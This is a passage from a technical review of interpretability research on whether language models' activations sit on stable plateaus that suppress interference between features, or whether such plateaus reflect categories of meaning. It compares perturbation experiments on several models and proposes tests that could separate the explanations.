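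The main experiments perturbed Gemma 2-9B at layer 2 and measured the response at layer 40, the second-to-last. For each pair of directions, they rotated 30 activations towards many mixtures of the two and recorded, for each mixture, the angle at which the median response crossed a threshold. The threshold was half the smaller of the two maximum responses along the pure directions. The angles for one pair trace out a curve whose shape gives p.

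The researchers built 33 contrastive directions, covering natural languages, programming languages and concepts such as wealth, gender and honesty. They kept only the 318 pairs of directions with little overlap, because making two strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would change what they represent. They also tested directions from an autoencoder and from MELBO, a method that searches for the directions with the largest effect on later layers.

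| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Main axes of variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Averages of random activation differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The contrastive result also held in models from five other families (Aya, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi), with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across changes to the layers, texts, thresholds and measures. Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones lowered p steadily from 2.4 to 2.

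The effect is consistent but small. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as either one alone to leave the plateau. For the median contrastive p of 2.3, this factor is 1.05, so if each pure direction leaves the plateau at 20°, the mixture leaves it at about 21°. If the thresholds were independent, the factor would be 1.41 and the mixture would leave at about 29°.

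The contrastive directions are probably imperfect, so the true effect could be larger. In the toy model of noise removal, using directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the true features reduced p from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6. But the toy model differs a lot from a language model, so *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* gives its exact values little weight.

The comparisons in the table also differ in strength. An even mixture of two isotropic directions is another isotropic direction, so p must be about 2 for them even if the network favors its features. The same is mostly true of averages of random differences. These two comparisons show that the measurement has little bias, while the main axes of variation are a more demanding control. The MELBO result is the weakest evidence for features, because MELBO selects directions for their large effect, and a mixture of two such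 directions is likely to have a smaller effect.

The SAE result doesn't necessarily contradict the March post, because the two made different comparisons. The March experiments compared SAE directions with random ones, and the June experiments compared them with mixtures of SAE directions. An SAE direction could leave the plateau about as late as a random direction and still leave slightly earlier than a mixture. The June experiments also used only the 33 features that were most active in a sample of 10,000 texts.

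*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* concludes that an exponent p above 2 seems necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest p turned up directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Other signs of robustness and correction

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers gave models two sentences and disturbed the activations of one with either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. All the models answered simple comprehension questions perfectly until the disturbance exceeded a certain strength.

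A model can keep the same top answer while its probabilities change, so correct answers do not imply a plateau. The models could also identify which sentence was disturbed. A Mistral Small model did so at dropout rates from 10% to 52% while still answering the simple questions correctly. Enough of the disturbance therefore reached later layers to affect the model's output. This means the model did not completely remove such noise, though it may still remove smaller errors.

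*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct form of correction. In five of seven major open models, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream. This shows that later layers can undo part of what earlier ones write, which a transformer would need to do to clean its residual stream. But a layer can counteract another without distinguishing features from interference, so the finding does not show that the models apply thresholds to features.

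### How the predictions have fared

The 40° plateau in GPT-2 small is within the predicted limit of 48° to 60° for rotations, but this is weak evidence for the prediction because a shorter plateau, or none at all, would also be within the limit.

The theory also predicts that the boundary lies near the midpoint between two real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues found the steepest point 52% of the way along on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The average is weak evidence because the order of the two texts is arbitrary. Swapping them would tend to move an off-center boundary to the other side of the middle, so the average would probably be near 50% wherever the boundaries fell. The small spread is more informative, because the standard deviation would be about 29 percentage points if boundaries were equally likely to fall anywhere on the path.

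| Prediction | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations lie on plateaus | GPT-2 and newer models resist small perturbations, but the surroundings slope gently and some text pairs show no plateau | Met in part |
| Feature directions leave the plateau sooner than random ones | Contrastive directions do, while SAE directions often do not | Met in part |
| Pure features leave sooner than their mixtures | p is above 2 in six models, but the difference in length is only about 5% | Met, by a small margin |
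| More layers make the boundary sharper | Clear in GPT-2 Large, with a weaker effect in late layers | Met |
| Rotations leave the plateau by 48° to 60° | About 40° in GPT-2 small | Met, but an easy test |
| A path between two texts has one sharp boundary near its middle | Steepest point close to the middle in GPT-2 small, but no clear boundary for some pairs in GPT-2 Large | Met in part |
| Adding or exchanging features leads to a new plateau | Synthetic activations made of SAE features had weaker plateaus than real ones | Failed for SAE features |
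| More features per dimension make plateaus narrower | No comparison of models that differ only in crowding | Untested |
| Important and trivial features have the same kind of boundary | No comparison of features matched in everything but importance | Untested |
| Active continuous features have no plateau along their value | No test with a known continuous feature | Untested |

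## Do plateaus come from error correction or from categories of meaning?

The plateaus in language models fit the theory of error correction, but several simpler explanations that don't require superposition predict many of the same results. Plateaus might be categories of meaning, with a boundary wherever the model stops treating two texts as alike. Any accurate model might have plateaus around familiar inputs. Or the steep zones between plateaus might lie where activations no longer resemble those the model produces from real text.

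### Stable regions and meaning

The main evidence that plateaus come from categories of meaning is from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. As in the GPT-2 Large experiments, they moved the last token's early activation in small steps from one prompt's value to another's. They measured how far the final activation had moved, as a share of its movement over the whole path.

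One dissimilar pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". In the smallest Qwen2 model, the curve for this pair was flat, jumped, and was flat again. One similar pair was "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" followed by "mist" or "dust", and its curve was nearly straight. Three dissimilar pairs and three similar pairs followed this pattern. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, their term for plateaus, while similar prompts probably share one.

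They then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In both model families, the median curve was steeper for larger models. It was nearly straight in untrained OLMo models and became steeper with training, so the architecture alone does not produce the plateaus. The curve stopped getting steeper earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. During training, two-dimensional slices through three activations changed from a smooth gradient into distinct regions, some of which seemed to split later.

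A model should develop this way whether it learns finer distinctions or learns more features and suppresses their interference. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they do not explain the exception. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* later reported plateaus in Gemma 2-9B.

Plateaus are linked less strongly to meaning than to model size and training. One of the dissimilar pairs of prompts was "And then she picked up the phone to call her" and the same sentence ending in "him". The two are close in meaning, but the model's top prediction was "mom" for one and a full stop for the other. The regions may therefore correspond to the model's next-token predictions, which are only loosely related to meaning as a reader would understand it. In larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs differed less. Janiak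 and colleagues suspect that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

In their larger test of meaning, Janiak and colleagues sorted random pairs by the steepest slope of the curve, where a straight line has a slope of 1. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 always ended in the same token, and pairs above 10 ended in different ones. The researchers count this as evidence that regions follow meaning, but one of the low-slope pairs is "003:006 And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which have little in common except the final "the".

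After one layer, the last token's activation probably still depends mostly on that token, so the activations for two texts that end in "the" are close together. Almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. The curve also plots change as a fraction of the total, so it looks the same whether the total is large or small. The short distance between the activations may therefore explain the result without any shared meaning.

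### Classifiers stretch the space near their boundaries

Image classifiers provide better evidence that categories can produce steep boundaries. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a network enlarges a tiny patch of its input space. The enlargement factor is √det(JᵀJ), where J is the matrix of slopes of the activations with respect to the inputs. For example, a layer that triples lengths in one direction and halves them in the perpendicular direction multiplies a patch's area by 1.5.

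They first trained networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 5 to 250 neurons to separate points on either side of a wavy line. The enlargement had no clear relation to the line before training, but was greatest near it afterward. They also proved that in infinitely wide random networks the enlargement depends only on an input's distance from the origin, so any relation to the categories has to come from training.

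The same happened in a 34-layer image classifier. On a path from a picture of a horse to one of a frog, the enlargement peaked near the point where the predicted class changed. Among three pictures of different classes, it was greatest where several class boundaries met. The difference in enlargement between class boundaries and interiors grew with depth. Sharpening with depth is also expected under error correction, so the sharpening in GPT-2 Large does not favor either explanation.

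Magnification followed the network's own categories, even when they were wrong. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found it along incorrect decision boundaries, but not between three correctly classified pictures of the same class. A network trained without labels, using a method called Barlow Twins, also magnified the boundaries of a classifier that the researchers fitted afterwards. SimCLR, another method that doesn't use labels, produced no clear pattern, perhaps because it rescales its outputs.

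A network with two inputs and 250 neurons does not need superposition, so steep boundaries can arise without it. But the classifier experiments perturbed images or points, usually along one- or two-dimensional slices, while the language model experiments perturbed internal activations. Next-token predictions are also less sharply divided than ten image classes. The classifier experiments therefore show that categories are enough to produce plateaus, but not that they cause the plateaus in language models.

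### Correct behaviour without superposition

In a comment on the 2024 GPT-2 post by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, Lawrence Chan argued that two ordinary assumptions would explain its results. Chan is a co-author of the theory by Hänni and colleagues that the post set out to test. His assumptions were:

1. The model behaves correctly on inputs like its training data, and the correct behaviour does not change much when the input changes slightly.
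2. The model encodes information along directions and reads it out linearly.

Chan illustrated this with an exam question that follows five solved examples. Different examples give slightly different activations, but the correct answer stays the same. A model that reliably answers correctly must therefore give nearly the same output for all these activations. Training doesn't require this for activations that the model never produces, so they need not lie on plateaus.

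The second assumption explains why the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. A perturbation along a readout direction changes that reading by the perturbation's full length, while a random perturbation barely changes any single reading, as in the threshold calculation. This holds whether the model has 10 features or 20,000. Chan therefore saw the experiments mainly as a check that the measuring techniques worked.

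Heimersheim agreed that the experiments could not show whether the model used superposition. He had assumed superposition and wanted to test for error correction. But he replied that Chan's first assumption describes what the model does without explaining how it does it. He considered three possible mechanisms:

- **A wide margin.** The probabilities change, but the top answer had such a large lead that it stays on top. Heimersheim thought this unlikely, because he did not expect the KL divergence to behave that way.
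- **The final conversion.** The last steps, which turn activations into probabilities, hide the change. Heimersheim ruled this out with the last-layer test, in which the difference between directions had disappeared.
- **The layers in between.** These layers shrink a perturbation if it starts from a typical activation. His distance measurements supported this, and he took it to be Chan's view too.

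The third mechanism still requires a nonlinear step, such as ReLUs that respond only above a threshold. Heimersheim concluded that some form of error correction is needed to explain the results, though not necessarily the kind that computation in superposition requires.

The last-layer test does not rule out Chan's explanation, because both Chan and Heimersheim locate the effect in the intermediate layers. The test also concerned the result on sensitive directions, which Heimersheim later became somewhat less confident in.

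Heimersheim's point about mechanism is sound. If every later step were linear, the output would change in proportion to the perturbation from the start. It would change more slowly in random directions, but it would have no flat region followed by a steep one. Chan's first assumption also requires a nonlinear step, because the model has to ignore some differences between inputs and respond strongly to others. The remaining disagreement is whether the model removes interference between features or the ordinary variation between texts that call for the same answer. A model without superposition would still have to remove that variation.

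To behave correctly, a model needs to be flat only in the directions in which similar texts differ. This requirement does not directly explain why a model would also resist random perturbations in directions in which texts rarely differ. Training might produce that resistance anyway. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) that image classifiers are highly invariant to features that do not help to separate the classes.

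### Distance from the training data

In the original post, Heimersheim also raised the simpler possibility that the plateau result only means GPT-2 behaves strangely away from its normal activations. Training has smoothed the model's responses around real activations, but a random vector, or a point halfway between the activations of two texts, lies outside the region that training covered.

Image classifiers provide good evidence for this pattern. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) studied a network that classified all its training images of handwritten digits correctly. They moved the input along an ellipse through three of these images, each of a different digit, and measured how fast the class probabilities changed. This rate dropped sharply near each image and rose between them. Along random ellipses, which pass near no real image,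 it stayed about the same.

Sensitivity was also lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. Novak and colleagues point out that a mixture of two sevens looks more like a real digit than a mixture of a seven and a one. But a path between different digits also crosses a class boundary, so the result is equally consistent with plateaus that come from categories of meaning.

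Their experiments with random labels help to separate the two explanations. They trained pairs of networks on the same images, one with the correct labels and one with random labels, until both had learned every label. The networks with random labels were more sensitive. Familiarity with the data cannot explain this difference, because both networks saw the same images. Low sensitivity also seems to require that similar inputs have similar target outputs.

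Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity after the softmax, which makes any confident network look flat. With two classes, the slope of the softmax at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. This final step alone can therefore make a confident network look 25 times flatter, even if its earlier layers correct no errors. Some misclassified images had sensitivities many orders of magnitude lower than correctly classified ones, so a network can be wrong even where it is flat.

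A path between two texts often leaves the data and changes category at the same place. *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (Schneider, 2023) reports that classifiers' decision boundaries lie where training data is sparse. A sharp change halfway between two texts could therefore come from leaving the data, changing category, or both.

Recent experiments on language models make the simplest version of this explanation less plausible. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared real activations with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. For each pair of vectors, they moved the input around a circle through both and measured how fast the output moved.

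A zone of fast change usually separated two real activations, whereas two random vectors usually lay in the same region of slow change. A randomly chosen pair of real activations had a higher barrier between them than a randomly chosen pair of random vectors 94% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the model. So an unfamiliar activation is not necessarily sensitive, although random vectors in GPT-2 small had no plateaus around them.

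This result is compatible with plateaus coming from categories of meaning, since two random vectors may have no definite meanings for the model to switch between. Thresholds on boolean features would also produce it if both random vectors lie on the plateau where every feature is off.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that real activations usually grow in length as they pass through a layer, while matched random ones tend to shrink. After more layers, the random ones become more like real ones. They interpret this as error correction, in which the model moves unusual activations into more natural regions. Error correction in this sense is broader than noise suppression, because an activation could move towards a natural region without reducing the interference between its features.

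### One boundary with several causes

A feature's threshold can also be a boundary between meanings. Suppose a model represents "this text is in Chinese" as a boolean feature. A threshold that removes small errors from the feature's value also separates activations that lead to Chinese text from those that don't. Janiak and colleagues suggested in the abstract of their workshop paper that stable regions may contribute to error correction and may correspond to semantic distinctions.

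Finlayson and colleagues found boundaries of this sort between plateaus that attract nearby activations, which they call basins. English, Chinese and Greek had separate basins along the directions between languages. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusing a request and complying with it also had separate basins. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

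Finlayson and colleagues also used the basins to steer the model from English to Chinese. They chose the strength of the perturbation separately for each input so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin. Compared with a fixed strength, this reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19% and increased Chinese tokens by 4%. The boundaries therefore affect the model's behaviour, which we would expect whether they come from categories or from thresholds.

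The English basin covered a much larger range of angles than the others. Models see far more English than Greek in training, so a difference in size fits the explanation based on familiarity. Error correction could produce it as well, because the best cutoff for a feature depends on how often the feature is on. If a reading is 0 or 1 plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the feature is on in a fraction q of inputs, the cutoff with the fewest mistakes is

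1/2 + σ² ln((1 − q)/q).

In the running example, 20 of 10,000 features are on and the noise is 0.14, so q is 0.002 and the best cutoff is about 0.62. The plateau for "off" is then wider than the plateau for "on".

Pure concept directions leave the plateau slightly sooner than their mixtures, but this does not show which explanation is right either. In one example from *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, the two directions stood for wealth and gender, and steering Gemma along both at once produced text that was poverty-themed and feminine. The model responds to the two concepts somewhat separately, but both are also categories of meaning. The study's 33 concept directions could all be at right angles to each other in a model with thousands of dimensions, so a model without superposition could have a threshold for each of them.

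The explanations largely address different questions. Categories explain where the boundaries lie, correct behaviour explains why training would favor them, and thresholds explain how the network makes them. But the explanations conflict over whether interference is part of the cause.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

If networks form plateaus to suppress interference, the plateaus should depend on how much interference there is. An explanation based only on categories of meaning and correct behaviour does not predict this dependence.

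| Test | Prediction if interference is the cause | Prediction if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Train toy networks on one task with different numbers of features per dimension (m/d) | Plateaus change with crowding | Plateaus stay about the same |
| Look for boundaries between inputs with the same meaning | Sharp boundary wherever a boolean feature flips and the output depends on it | No sharp boundary within a category |
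| Compare plateau width with interference, input by input | Narrower plateaus where interference is larger | No relation among equally typical inputs |
| Remove the neurons that apply thresholds | Unrelated features become noisier, even without a perturbation | Boundaries blur, but unrelated features stay as they were |

One test would vary how crowded the features are, using deep toy networks with widths from 200 to 2,000 that all compute the same functions of 1,000 boolean features. At widths of 1,000 or more, every feature can have its own dimension, so the network need not have any interference to suppress. If the plateaus look the same at those widths as at 200, superposition is not their cause. Random perturbations would make this comparison misleading, because a perturbation of the same length changes each feature's reading about 3.2 times as much at a width of 200 as at 2,000. Perturbing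 along the known feature directions avoids this problem.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test. Borobia and colleagues varied the number of features per neuron in 400 trained networks but measured cross-talk instead of plateaus. The two-input classifiers of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues have steep boundaries without crowding, but they don't show whether crowding changes the width of a plateau. Comparing language models of different sizes cannot replace the test, because larger models also have more layers, probably have more features, and make better predictions.

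Researchers have partly tested what happens between inputs with the same meaning. As the category explanation predicts, the image classifiers did not magnify the space between correctly classified pictures of the same class. Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves for similar prompts in the smallest Qwen2 model, but they had only three such pairs.

A stricter test would use a difference that is trivial to a reader but affects the output. "Colour" and "color" mean the same, but a model should continue the first in British spelling and the second in American. Researchers would compare this pair with one that differs in meaning, choosing the pairs so that the distance between activations and the total change in output are the same for both. An equally sharp boundary for the spelling pair would be evidence against the view that plateaus come from broad categories of meaning. If spelling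 also counted as a category of meaning, along with every other difference that affects the prediction, this explanation would make the same predictions as one based on feature thresholds.

In a toy network with known features, researchers could keep one feature off, vary the others, and check whether its plateau narrows as interference brings its reading closer to the threshold. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. In a language model, they would first need good estimates of the features and of how the model reads them. Giglemiani and colleagues found weaker plateaus around synthetic activations, which might be due to extra interference or to combinations of features that never occur in real text.

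The effect of removing thresholds has been tested only coarsely. Freezing all the MLPs in GPT-2 Large removed the plateaus, but every explanation that relies on a nonlinear step predicts that result. A more selective experiment would replace the neurons suspected of suppressing interference with their best linear approximations, then measure feature readings on ordinary, unperturbed inputs. If those neurons do suppress interference, replacing them should add more noise to the readings of unrelated absent features than replacing randomly chosen neurons does.

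Finding the right neurons in a language model would be hard. On paths between prompts in the smallest Qwen2 model, Janiak and colleagues typically saw one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer's MLP changed sign. It would be more practical to start with a trained toy network, where we know both the features and the neurons that read them.
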